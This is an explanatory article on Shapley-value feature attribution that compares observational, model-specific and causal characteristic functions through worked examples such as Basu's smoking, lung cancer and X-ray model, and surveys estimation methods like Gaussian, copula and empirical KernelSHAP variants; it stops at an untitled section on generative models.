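# Observational, model-specific and causal characteristic functions in feature attribution

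## How a characteristic function turns a prediction into feature scores

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. The model takes in features, such as a person's age, income and blood pressure, and returns an output, such as a risk or a price. An attribution method gives each feature a score for its share in that output. A loan applicant might use these scores to learn why a loan was refused, and a doctor might use them to learn why a model gave a warning.

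Many of these methods rest on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for dividing a group's joint earnings among its players. According to the software paper *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), researchers first applied the rule to model predictions in 2010. It became popular only after Lundberg and Lee presented a version called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

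The rule works on a characteristic function, v, rather than directly on the model. For every set S of features, v(S) is the output to expect from the model when only the features in S have known or fixed values. The set S is called the coalition, and the features outside it are the dropped features. Three characteristic functions are in common use, and the rule can split the same model's prediction differently depending on which one it uses.

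### The gap that the scores divide

Take a model f and one input x = (x_1, …, x_n), the case that needs explaining. Shapley scores divide the gap between the model's output for this case, f(x), and its average output over the data, E[f(X)]. The capital X stands for a random case from the data, the small x for the case at hand. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a model of salaries, where the score for age is the contribution of this person's age to the distance between their predicted salary and the average one. Some methods measure the gap from the output for a single reference input instead. Such an input can be arbitrary, which is why Taufiq and colleagues prefer the average. With φ_i as the score of feature i, the requirement is

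f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_n.

A score can be negative, when a feature pulls the output below what it would otherwise be.

For a linear model with independent features, each feature simply gets its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Dividing the prediction is harder when features interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two conditions both hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition holds in half of all cases, independently of the other. The average output is 1/4, and a case that meets both conditions gets 1, so there is 3/4 to divide. Learning that the first condition holds raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, and then learning that the second holds raises it to 1. In the opposite order, the second condition adds 1/4 and the first adds 1/2. There is no reason to prefer either order, so Shapley's rule averages the two, and each condition gets 3/8.

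### The Shapley formula and its axioms

With n features there are n! orders in which they can join the coalition one at a time. In each order a feature earns the change in v at the moment it joins, and its Shapley value is its average earning over all orders. Since many orders put the same set S ahead of feature i, it is shorter to sum over sets:

φ_i = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

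where S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: these members can stand in |S|! different arrangements, and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)!. With three features, the contribution of i to the empty coalition has weight 1/3, and so has its contribution to the other two together. Its contribution to each of the two single-feature coalitions has weight 1/6.

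This rule is the only way of sharing that satisfies all four of the properties, or axioms, below. N is the set of all features and ∅ is the empty set.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition without them get the same score.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
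- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets a score of zero.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that efficiency holds within each single order, because when the successive changes in v are added, all terms cancel except the first and last. Any weighted average over the orders therefore preserves the total. Equal weights also guarantee symmetry, which some other weightings do not.

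All four axioms are conditions on the game v, not on the model f. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) stress this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using an example from Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. A model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. The first equals 2 with probability p and the second with probability q. When both equal 2, their scores are 1 − p and 1 − q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the first feature gets 0.1 and the second 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi counted this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues replied that v is not symmetric here, and that the result is sensible because the feature whose value is further from its mean accounts for more of the deviation from the average output. Their reply is convincing for symmetry, but the same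 distinction means that a feature the model never uses is a null player only if the chosen v makes it one.

The same caution applies to Lundberg and Lee's well-known proof that only one additive attribution method matches the model's output, gives missing features a score of zero, and never lowers a feature's score when its contribution grows. The proof assumes a rule for turning a coalition into a model input, so it determines the scores only after someone has chosen how to construct v from f.

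The scores are also computed from v in the same way whichever v an analyst picks. A model with n features has 2^n coalitions, more than a million for n = 20, so software rarely evaluates them all. KernelSHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, recasts the Shapley formula as a weighted regression. It fits scores so that their sum over each coalition S is as close as possible to v(S), with the greatest weight on very small and very large coalitions. It can do this from a random sample of coalitions. Jullum and colleagues report that better sampling and weighting can match the standard accuracy with 5 to 50 per cent of the coalitions. To compute scores for a different v, Heskes and colleagues had to change little in an existing package beyond how it draws values for the dropped features.

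### What stands in for a missing input

A trained model needs a value for every feature. A model fitted on age, income and blood pressure has no output for "age 50, rest unknown", so something must replace the features outside S before v(S) can be computed. Lundberg and Lee say they use an expectation because most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs.

One option is to train a separate model on each subset of the features and compare the predictions, as an older method, Shapley regression values, does for linear models. The resulting scores describe the whole family of models more than the one in use. Another option is to replace each missing feature with a fixed reference value, such as zero or the mean. This takes one run of the model per subset, but the scores then depend on the reference.

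The observational, model-specific and causal functions all keep the values x_S of the coalition, draw values for the dropped features from a reference distribution, run the model on each completed input and average the outputs. So v(S) is the average of f(x_S, X_rest), where X_rest stands for the dropped features. The functions differ only in the distribution that supplies X_rest. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the choice of v often matters more than any other choice in Shapley-based attribution, and that it explains much of the disagreement between methods.

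### Seeing a value and setting a value

The choice of distribution matters mainly because features in real data are seldom independent. An analyst can account for a known value either by looking at the cases in which the feature happens to have that value or by imagining that the feature is set to it from outside.

An example from Heskes and colleagues shows the difference. Obesity and sleep apnea often occur together. Suppose that neither affects the other and that both stem from a genetic predisposition. The predisposition is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables dependent. (Heskes and colleagues note that the more usual view is that each condition worsens the other.) Suppose also, with invented numbers, that half the population carries the predisposition and that each condition occurs with probability 0.8 in carriers and 0.2 in everyone else. Half of all people then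 have sleep apnea, but the share among obese people is 0.68, because 80% of them are carriers. Learning that someone is obese makes it more likely that they carry the predisposition, and therefore that they have apnea. If an experimenter made randomly chosen people obese, the share of them with apnea would stay at 0.5, because the procedure would not change their genes.

A causal graph records assumptions of this kind with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point into it. In the example, the predisposition has one arrow to obesity and another to apnea. Judea Pearl's do-operator, written do(X_S = x_S), expresses an intervention on such a graph in which someone sets the features in S from outside. This removes the arrows into those features and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In the example, the share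 with apnea stays at 0.5 because the intervention removes the arrow from the predisposition to obesity.

If the graph has no cycles and contains every common cause, there is a simple formula for what an intervention does to the rest. Without an intervention, the joint probability of all features is a product with one factor per feature, namely the probability of that feature given its parents. An intervention deletes the factors of the features it sets and keeps the others:

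P(X_rest ∣ do(X_S = x_S)) = product over each dropped feature j of P(X_j ∣ parents of j),

where any parent that belongs to S has its fixed value. As a recipe for sampling, one goes through the features in causal order, writes in the fixed values for the coalition, and draws each dropped feature from its distribution given the parent values already in place.

The formula treats causes and effects differently. Suppose the causal graph has an arrow from season to temperature. If we set the season to winter, the temperature is drawn from its winter distribution. If we set the temperature to 13 degrees, all four seasons keep their usual frequencies. But observing a temperature of 13 degrees gives us information about the season, making spring or autumn more likely than summer. Intervening on a variable can therefore change only the distributions of its effects, while ordinary conditioning can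 also change the distributions of its causes.

Data on the two features alone cannot establish which causal graph is right, however much is collected. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal models with the same joint distribution of two features, including one with a direct arrow, one with the reverse arrow and one with a common cause. If obesity had caused apnea in the invented example, the records could have shown the same 0.68, and making people obese would then have raised the share with apnea to that level.

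### The three functions side by side

All three characteristic functions are averages of the model's output, and each takes the dropped features from a different source.

| Function | v(S) | Source of the dropped features | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | E[f(X) ∣ X_S = x_S] | Cases that share the coalition's values | How do the feature values go together with the model's output? |
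| Model-specific | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] | Their own joint distribution, whatever the coalition's values | Which inputs did the model respond to? |
| Causal | E[f(X) ∣ do(X_S = x_S)] | Their distribution after an intervention in a causal graph of the real-world features | What brought this output about, directly or by way of other features? |

In the obesity example, suppose a model predicts eight hours of sleep for people without apnea and six for people with it, and does not use obesity. The average prediction is seven hours. The prediction for a person with both conditions is six, so there is a difference of −1 to divide between the two features. The coalition that contains only apnea has v = 6 under every function, because apnea alone determines the output. For the coalition that contains only obesity, the observational function averages over obese people, 68 per cent of whom have apnea,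 and gives 8 − 2 × 0.68 = 6.64. The model-specific function draws apnea from the whole population and gives 7. The causal function also gives 7 if the two conditions share a cause, but 6.64 if obesity causes apnea.

The Shapley formula converts the values of v into feature scores. Under the observational function, obesity's score is half of (6.64 − 7) plus half of (6 − 6), or −0.18, and apnea's is −0.82. Under the model-specific function, obesity's score is 0 and apnea's is −1. The causal function gives the same scores as one or the other, depending on the graph.

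The scores add up to the same total under all three functions, because each function equals the average prediction when the coalition is empty and f(x) when it contains every feature. The choice of function affects only the coalitions in between, so it can change how credit is divided among the features but not the total. Checking that the scores add up correctly therefore cannot reveal that an analyst has used the wrong function for the question. When the features are independent, because no arrows or common causes link them, the three functions also agree on the intermediate coalitions and give the same scores.

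The model-specific function draws the dropped features from their joint distribution. This breaks their dependence on the features in the coalition but preserves their dependence on each other, which the small example doesn't show because it has only two features. This function, too, can be expressed as an intervention, if one treats the model's inputs as separate from the real-world features they copy and intervenes only on the inputs. Janzing and colleagues defend the function on that basis.

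The set of names observational, model-specific and causal comes from *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, a December 2020 preprint by Debraj Basu. Basu took the observational function from Lundberg and Lee and the model-specific one from Janzing and colleagues, then obtained the causal one by intervening on the real-world features instead of the model's inputs. Heskes and colleagues proposed the same causal function that year. Basu's formulas subtract the average prediction from each function so that v(∅) = 0. This doesn't affect the scores, because the constant cancels from every difference between values of v.

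Basu explained the purpose of the distinction using a model that predicts lung cancer. A model-specific function suits the question of why the model predicted cancer. The question of what caused the model to predict cancer is wider, because a gene that makes people more likely to smoke can be part of the answer even if the model uses only smoking as an input. The preprint includes a small numerical example, worked by hand, in which the three sets of scores differ.

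However, the preprint's experiments do not compare the three functions. Basu trained four kinds of model on standard data sets (census incomes, house prices, breast cancer and handwritten digits) and used the model-specific function throughout, but varied the summary of the model's output, using variance and two kinds of entropy as alternatives to the mean. A footnote explains that the other two functions were left out because the observational one requires the conditional density of the features and the causal one requires the causal graph. The preprint therefore supports the claim that the three functions differ, by definition and by example, but offers no experimental evidence on which of them serves a user better. Its causal scores also require the causal graph to be known already.

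### Names in the literature

Basu's three names are clear but not standard, and papers use the same word for different functions. The most confusing is "interventional". Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use it for the model-specific function, although they write that function as E[f(x) ∣ do(S)], which looks just like the causal one. They explain that it is model-specific because the intervention breaks the dependence between the features in S and the rest. Sarpong and Commey also call the model-specific function "marginal (interventional)". Taufiq and colleagues use "Interventional Shapley" for the general version with a do-operator, which can include causal relations among the real-world features and has the model-specific function as a special case. To avoid this confusion, Heskes and colleagues called their own scores "causal", because "interventional"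 already had the narrower meaning. Whatever name a paper uses, the function is model-specific if the distribution of the dropped features is the same for all values of the coalition and the calculation uses no causal graph of the real-world features.

The term "SHAP value" is also ambiguous. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the observational function, then assumed independent features to make the calculation feasible, which turns it into the model-specific function. Definitions and practice still differ. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational function as the standard in the field, while Jullum and colleagues find that almost all popular packages compute only the model-specific kind. These claims can both be true, the first of published definitions and the second of software.

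Do-Shapley explains a variable Y in the causal model, whereas the causal function explains the prediction f(X). *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) defines v(S) as E[Y ∣ do(S = s)]. *cc-Shapley* (2026) identifies the replacement of f(X) with Y as the only difference between do-Shapley and the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, but the difference can be large. In an example from Basu, chest pain is a consequence of lung cancer, not a cause. If a model uses chest pain to predict cancer, intervening on chest pain changes the prediction but not the cancer. Causal Shapley values would therefore give chest pain a share of the prediction, but do-Shapley values would give it no share of the disease.

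| Function | Name in the literature | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic function | Value function | Chen and colleagues; Heskes and colleagues; Taufiq and colleagues |
| Characteristic function | Contribution function | Jullum and colleagues |
| Observational | Conditional | Heskes and colleagues; Jullum and colleagues; Sarpong and Commey |
| Observational | Conditional Expectations Shapley (CES) | Sundararajan and Najmi |
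| Observational | On-manifold (a class that includes it) | Taufiq and colleagues |
| Model-specific | Marginal | Heskes and colleagues; Jullum and colleagues; Taufiq and colleagues |
| Model-specific | Interventional | Chen and colleagues; Sarpong and Commey |
| Model-specific | RB-Shap | Taufiq and colleagues |
| Causal | Causal Shapley values | Heskes and colleagues |
| Causal | Interventional Shapley (general form) | Taufiq and colleagues |
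| Causal, with Y in place of f(X) | Do-Shapley | *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* |

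## One prediction explained in three ways

The appendix to Basu's preprint contains an example small enough to check by hand. A model predicts whether a patient has dyspnoea (shortness of breath) from three yes-or-no features: smoking, lung cancer and a positive chest X-ray. In the causal graph, smoking affects cancer and cancer affects the X-ray. There are no other arrows between the features and no hidden common causes. The model outputs 1 for smokers with cancer and 0 for everyone else, so it never uses the X-ray. The prediction to be explained is the output of 1 for a patient who smokes, has cancer and has a positive X-ray.

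Basu's coalition values follow from a few probabilities. Smokers make up 30 per cent of the population. Cancer occurs in 3.2 per cent of smokers and 0.3 per cent of other people. The X-ray is positive for 90 per cent of people with cancer and 20 per cent of people without it. The numbers probably come from a teaching example in Korb and Nicholson's textbook *Bayesian Artificial Intelligence*. Arora and Hazan (2016) reproduce the example in *Lecture 13* of a Princeton course. The textbook also includes air pollution as a cause of cancer. Averaging over pollution gives a cancer rate of 3.2 per cent for smokers and 0.29 per cent for others, close to the rates used here. Pollution can be left out of the causal graph because it is independent of smoking and affects the X-ray only through cancer.

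In a population of 100,000, these probabilities give the following groups.

| Group | People | With a positive X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with cancer | 960 | 864 |
| Smokers without cancer | 29,040 | 5,808 |
| Non-smokers with cancer | 210 | 189 |
| Non-smokers without cancer | 69,790 | 13,958 |

The model outputs 1 for 960 people in 100,000, so its average output is 0.0096. It outputs 1 for this patient, so the patient's scores must sum to 1 − 0.0096 = 0.9904.

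### The value of each coalition

The next table gives v(S) minus the average output for every coalition between the empty one and the full one.

| Coalition | Observational | Model-specific | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.0224 | 0.0021 | 0.0224 |
| Cancer | 0.8109 | 0.2904 | 0.2904 |
| X-ray | 0.0319 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoking + cancer | 0.9904 | 0.9904 | 0.9904 |
| Smoking + X-ray | 0.1199 | 0.0021 | 0.0224 |
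| Cancer + X-ray | 0.8109 | 0.2904 | 0.2904 |

The observational function averages the model's output over the people who share the coalition's values. Of the 30,000 smokers, 960 have cancer, so smoking alone gives 0.032, which is 0.0224 above the average. Of the 1,170 people with cancer, 960 smoke, so cancer alone gives 0.8205. Adding the X-ray to cancer doesn't change this number, because the X-ray depends only on cancer and adds no information about smoking once cancer is known. Adding the X-ray to smoking raises the expected output from 0.032 to 0.1295, because 864 of the 6,672 smokers with a positive X-ray have cancer.

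To compute the model-specific function, we write the chosen value into everyone's record, leave the other entries alone, and average the model's outputs. With "smoker" in all 100,000 records, the model outputs 1 for the 1,170 people with cancer, so the average is 0.0117. With "cancer" in all records instead, it outputs 1 for the 30,000 smokers, so the average is 0.3. Changing the X-ray entry does not change any output.

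The causal function changes a feature in the world, so features further down the graph can change too. If everyone smoked, cancer would occur at the smokers' rate, so v is 0.032. If everyone had cancer, 30 per cent would still smoke, because cancer does not affect smoking in this graph, so v is 0.3. Making every X-ray positive would not change who smokes or who has cancer, so v for the X-ray alone stays at the average of 0.0096. For the same reason, adding the X-ray to smoking or to cancer leaves v at 0.032 or 0.3, respectively.

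### From coalition values to scores

Three features can join in six orders. For smoking's observational score, we need what smoking adds in each. It comes first in two orders and adds 0.0224. In one order it joins when only cancer is present and adds 0.9904 − 0.8109 = 0.1795. In another it joins when only the X-ray is present and adds 0.1199 − 0.0319 = 0.0880. In the last two it joins after both and again adds 0.1795. The average is

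(2 × 0.0224 + 0.1795 + 0.0880 + 2 × 0.1795) / 6 = 0.1119.

The other two functions take less calculation because the X-ray never changes v under either of them. It therefore scores zero, which leaves a game between smoking and cancer with only two orders. Smoking's causal score is 0.3612, the average of its contributions when it comes first (0.0224) and second (0.9904 − 0.2904 = 0.7). The same calculation with 0.0021 in place of 0.0224 gives its model-specific score.

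| Function | Smoking | Cancer | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.1119 | 0.8516 | 0.0269 |
| Model-specific | 0.3510 | 0.6394 | 0 |
| Causal | 0.3612 | 0.6292 | 0 |

All nine scores match the ones that Basu published. (The preprint gives the full coalition as 0.9906 in places, but its own scores add up to 0.9904.)

Under the observational function, cancer gets most of the credit because it nearly determines the output on its own. About 82 per cent of people with cancer smoke, so learning that a cancer patient also smokes raises the expected output by only 0.18. The X-ray gets a small score because a positive result is evidence of cancer. Basu accepts these scores as a description of how the features are associated with the prediction, but others object to giving any credit to a feature that the model ignores.

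The model-specific function reduces the X-ray's score to zero and triples smoking's. It draws smoking from the whole population even when cancer is in the coalition, so the expected output for a cancer patient is 0.3, and smoking then adds 0.7. Cancer still scores 0.288 higher than smoking, although the model treats the two identically. In a game between two features, the difference between their scores always equals the difference between the values of their single-feature coalitions, here 0.3 − 0.0117. As in the earlier example of a model that adds two features, the rarer feature value gets more credit.

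The causal function moves 0.0102 from cancer to smoking. Basu's reason is that smoking may have caused the cancer, and so affected the output indirectly as well as directly. The transfer is small, even though smoking multiplies the risk of cancer by more than ten, because the scores measure absolute changes in the expected output, and making everyone smoke would raise the cancer rate only from 1.17 to 3.2 per cent. The Shapley formula then halves this difference, because smoking is added before cancer in only half of the orders.

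Smoking's causal score is also more than three times its observational score, even though both functions count its influence on cancer. The difference arises when cancer joins before smoking. Observing cancer is strong evidence of smoking, which leaves little for smoking to add, whereas setting cancer by intervention gives no evidence of smoking. For the same reason, a positive X-ray, which is an effect of cancer, gets no causal credit. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* proves that a variable has a do-Shapley value of zero if it is not a direct or indirect cause of the outcome.

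### A model that uses only cancer

Basu then replaces the model with one that outputs 1 for anyone with cancer, whether or not they smoke. The graph, the probabilities and the patient stay the same. The average output is now 0.0117, so the gap to divide among the features is 0.9883.

| Function | Smoking | Cancer | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.0199 | 0.9392 | 0.0292 |
| Model-specific | 0 | 0.9883 | 0 |
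| Causal | 0.0102 | 0.9782 | 0 |

(Two of Basu's printed figures, 0.0293 for the X-ray and 0.9884 for cancer, differ from these in the last digit.)

Smoking now has three different scores, although the model does not use it directly. Its model-specific score is therefore zero. Its causal score is 0.0102, the same amount that the causal function transferred to smoking in the first model, because smoking raises the cancer rate by the same amount in both.

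Smoking's observational score is about twice its causal one. Smoking adds 0.0203 under both functions when it joins first, and nothing under either once cancer is present. The functions differ when smoking joins after the X-ray but before cancer. Under the observational function, smoking and the X-ray reinforce each other as evidence. A positive X-ray alone puts the probability of cancer at 0.0506, and learning that the patient also smokes raises it to 0.1295, a gain of 0.0789. Under the causal function, the X-ray has no effect on cancer, so the gain is still 0.0203.

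The observational function gives the X-ray a higher score than smoking because the score measures evidence of cancer, and a positive X-ray is stronger evidence. Someone who used this ranking to guide prevention would wrongly start with the X-ray.

### Explaining the error instead of the output

The patient in Basu's example does not have dyspnoea, so the first model's prediction is wrong. Basu also applies the three functions to this error. They now divide up the loss, which is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right, and Basu adds the true outcome to the three features as a fourth player. In the textbook example, dyspnoea occurs in 65 per cent of people with cancer and 30 per cent of people without it. With these rates the average loss is 0.3012. This patient's loss is 1, so the remaining 0.6988 is divided among the four players.

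The score for the absence of dyspnoea is 0.145 under the observational function, −0.064 under the model-specific one and 0.031 under the causal one. The choice of function can change whether a variable appears to have made the error more or less likely.

The sign changes because the functions fill in the rest of the patient's record differently. Suppose we add the absence of dyspnoea to a coalition that contains only cancer. Most people with cancer smoke, so the model usually outputs 1 for them and is wrong if they have no dyspnoea. The observational expected loss therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.82. The model-specific function draws the value for smoking from the general population, where most people do not smoke. The model then usually outputs 0, which is right for someone without dyspnoea, and the expected loss falls from 0.42 to 0.30.

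The causal expected loss also falls at this step, from 0.56 to 0.30. But it rises more steeply when the absence of dyspnoea is added to smoking and cancer. Cancer causes dyspnoea in this graph, so the model's output of 1 would be right for 65 per cent of people after an intervention that gave them cancer. The expected loss is therefore 0.35, and adding the absence of dyspnoea raises it to 1. The model-specific function starts from 0.70 at that point because it draws dyspnoea from a population in which only about 30 per cent have it, so its rise is smaller and does not outweigh the falls elsewhere.

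### When the functions agree

The columns of the coalition table coincide in some rows and not in others, and the causal graph explains which. In an acyclic graph without hidden common causes, as described earlier, an intervention deletes the factors of the features it sets from the joint probability. Conditioning on x_S keeps all the factors and divides by P(x_S), so the two distributions are related by

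P(x_rest ∣ x_S) = P(x_rest ∣ do(x_S)) × [product over i in S of P(x_i ∣ parents of i)] / P(x_S).

Suppose the coalition contains all the causes of its members. The bracket then contains only values of features in the coalition, so it does not change with the values of the dropped features. Both distributions sum to 1, so the bracket divided by P(x_S) must equal 1. The causal and observational functions therefore agree on such a coalition for any model.

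The causal and model-specific functions agree if the coalition affects none of the dropped features that the model uses. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves that intervening on variables with no directed path to an outcome leaves that outcome unchanged. The dropped features that the model uses therefore keep their usual joint distribution, which is the distribution the model-specific function draws them from.

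All three functions agree on every coalition when the features are independent. The features in Basu's first model are dependent, but the other two conditions account for every row.

| Coalition | Are all causes of its members inside it? | Does it affect a dropped feature that the model uses? | Functions that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Yes | Yes, cancer | Observational and causal |
| Cancer | No, smoking is missing | No | Model-specific and causal |
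| X-ray | No, smoking and cancer are missing | No | Model-specific and causal |
| Smoking + cancer | Yes | No | All three |
| Smoking + X-ray | No, cancer is missing | Yes, cancer | None |
| Cancer + X-ray | No, smoking is missing | No | Model-specific and causal |

The coalition of smoking and the X-ray meets none of the conditions, because the features are dependent, the coalition lacks a cause of the X-ray, and smoking affects the missing cancer feature, which the model uses. The result depends on the probability of cancer, which differs between the three functions. The observational function uses both known values as evidence and gives a probability of 0.1295. Under the causal function, smoking raises the probability to 0.032 and the X-ray has no effect. Under the model-specific function, neither value affects the probability, which stays at the population rate of 0.0117.

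These conditions guarantee agreement, but the functions can also agree without them. In Basu's second model, the coalition containing only cancer leaves out smoking, a cause of cancer, but all three functions still give it the same value because cancer alone determines the output. Sarpong and Commey write that the observational and model-specific functions agree only when the features are mutually independent. That is right if the functions have to agree for every possible model, but they can agree for a particular model and coalition without independence, as the row for smoking and cancer shows.

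Some methods restrict the Shapley average to orders in which causes join before their effects. In the two-feature case described in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), the causally later feature can be in the coalition only when the earlier one is. Every coalition then contains all the causes of its members. Heskes and colleagues prove that observational and causal scores coincide under this restriction if there are no hidden common causes, and *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) treats them as equivalent when the graph is known. Basu's graph permits only the order smoking, cancer, X-ray, so the observational and causal functions both give scores of 0.0224, 0.9680 and 0 in the first model.

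With the restriction, the model-specific scores become 0.0021, 0.9883 and 0, which still do not match the others. According to the supplement to *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, the restriction does not change model-specific scores. This holds for models that add up the effects of their features, but here smoking and cancer interact, and the restriction lowers smoking's score from 0.3510 to 0.0021.

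Hidden common causes undermine only the agreement between the observational and causal functions. In the earlier example, obesity and sleep apnea share a genetic predisposition. Obesity has no causes among the features, so the coalition of obesity alone passes the test, yet the observational and causal functions gave it different values. The causal and model-specific functions still agree because intervening on obesity does not change apnea. Heskes and colleagues show that causal Shapley values equal model-specific ones if hidden common causes account for all the dependence among the features, and equal observational ones if the dependence comes entirely from features that act on each other in both directions.

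## Conditioning on observed feature values

The observational function describes how the expected prediction changes as an analyst learns the values of the features. When the analyst learns that a person is 70, the expected prediction changes from the average output for everyone to the average output for 70-year-olds. Each further value changes it again. A feature's observational score is the average change when its value is learned, taken over all orders in which the features could be learned.

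Among all predictions of the model's output that use only the coalition's values, v(S) has the smallest mean squared error. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) mention this property in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* when they choose the expectation over alternatives such as the median. A feature therefore gets credit for being informative about the output. The calculation doesn't distinguish between causes, effects and mere correlates, so it needs no causal graph.

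A simulation by Chen and colleagues shows how credit spreads between correlated features. Their model is f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the case to explain has the value 1 for all three. With independent features, the scores are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features instead have a correlation of ρ, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to ρ, so the second feature adds 2 + 3ρ when it joins before the third. When it joins after the third, the expected value of x₂ is already ρ, so it adds only 2 − 2ρ. Its score is the average, 2 + ρ/2, and the third feature's score is 3 − ρ/2. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2.5. The model-specific scores stay at 2 and 3 at any correlation.

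### A conditional distribution for every coalition

The observational function requires the distribution of the dropped features given the coalition's values, which is different for every coalition. Excluding the empty and full coalitions, n features form 2ⁿ − 2 coalitions, or 1,022 for ten features and 16,382 for fourteen. The model-specific function can use the same sample of training cases for all of them.

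The calculation is slow even for a linear model with normally distributed features, where a formula gives every conditional expectation exactly. Chen and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of n³2ⁿ operations, because each coalition requires a matrix inversion. They also found that, for linear models, the exponential part depends on the correlations between the features but not on the case being explained. An analyst can therefore compute it once, store the result, and explain each new case with a few matrix multiplications. If there are too many features even for that, the analyst can approximate the stored part from a random sample of feature orderings, though the estimates converge more slowly when the correlations are stronger. For non-linear models with dependent features, Aas and colleagues knew of no explicit formula.

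### Exact matching and sparse data

The most direct way to estimate v(S) is exact matching, which averages the output over the people who share the coalition's values, as in Basu's example. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi describe a short algorithm based on exact matching. It takes the features one at a time in some order, deletes every row that differs from the case on that feature, and records the change in the average output of the remaining rows. Averaging each feature's changes over all orders gives its score.

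But continuous measurements seldom repeat exactly. Suppose none of the feature values in x occurs in any other row of the data. Conditioning on the first feature then leaves only the row for x, so the expected output changes from E[f(X)] to f(x), and conditioning on the later features doesn't change it further. Each of the n features comes first in an equal share of the orders, so each gets the same score, (f(x) − E[f(X)]) / n, even if the model relies on only one of them.

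Sundararajan and Najmi examined the problem on data from 442 diabetes patients. The ten features are age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, and the target is disease progression a year later. They fitted a linear model and explained its predictions for 20 patients. With exact matching, the scores for body mass index varied more between patients than the scores for sex. But they point out that adding slight noise to the data would make all ten features' scores identical, because no value would then occur twice.

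The authors tried to solve this by counting two values as a match if they differ by less than a set fraction of the feature's standard deviation. Fractions of 0.1 and 0.2 gave different scores, and they had no rule for choosing between them. A small fraction leaves too few cases to average, while a large one ignores part of the dependence between the features.

### Gaussian, copula and empirical estimates

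Aas and colleagues kept KernelSHAP's Shapley calculation but replaced its assumption that features are independent with several ways of estimating their dependence.

The Gaussian method assumes that the features jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution. Let μ be the vector of means and Σ the covariance matrix, with subscripts for the blocks that belong to the coalition S and to the rest. Given x_S, the dropped features are again normal, with

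mean μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

and covariance Σ_rest,rest − Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ Σ_S,rest.

If the features are jointly Gaussian, the mean of the dropped features shifts in proportion to how far the known values are from their own means, and the spread of the dropped features narrows. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, observing x₁ gives the second feature a mean of ρx₁ and a variance of 1 − ρ². An analyst only has to estimate the mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ once from the training data and can then use them for every coalition.

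Real features are often skewed, and the copula method allows for this. It uses each feature's ranks to convert its values to a normal scale, draws samples there using the Gaussian formulas, and converts the samples back to the original scale. Each feature's distribution can then have any shape, but the method still assumes that the dependence between features is Gaussian.

The empirical method makes neither assumption. It computes the distance D between the case and each training row, using only the coalition's features and adjusting for their scales and correlations. Each row gets a weight of exp(−D²/2σ²). The method then combines the case's values for the coalition's features with each row's values for the dropped features, runs the model on these inputs, and takes the weighted average of the outputs. The bandwidth σ works like the matching window. When σ is small, the estimate relies on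 a few close neighbours, so it has little bias but much random error. As σ grows, the weights become nearly equal and the method approaches the original KernelSHAP.

Neighbours become scarce when the coalition has many features, so the paper also tests a combined approach that uses the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features and the Gaussian or copula method for larger ones.

They tested all of these on simulated data, for which they could compute the true observational scores. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, the original KernelSHAP did worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. A harder test had ten features with skewed, heavy-tailed distributions and a boosted decision tree model. The table gives the average absolute error of the scores.

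| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Original KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP (a method for tree models) | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical, σ = 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Empirical and copula combined | 0.236 |
| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

The table measures error as distance from the observational scores, so it is not evidence that KernelSHAP gives a worse explanation to someone who wants model-specific scores.

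The authors also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. The original KernelSHAP and the best combined method agreed on features nearly independent of the others, but disagreed strongly on the highest checking account balance, which is related to many other features. The authors then sorted the features into twelve groups and added up the scores in each. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the combined method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. Nobody knows the true observational scores for these data, so the case shows only how much the choice of method can matter.

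### Generative models and regression

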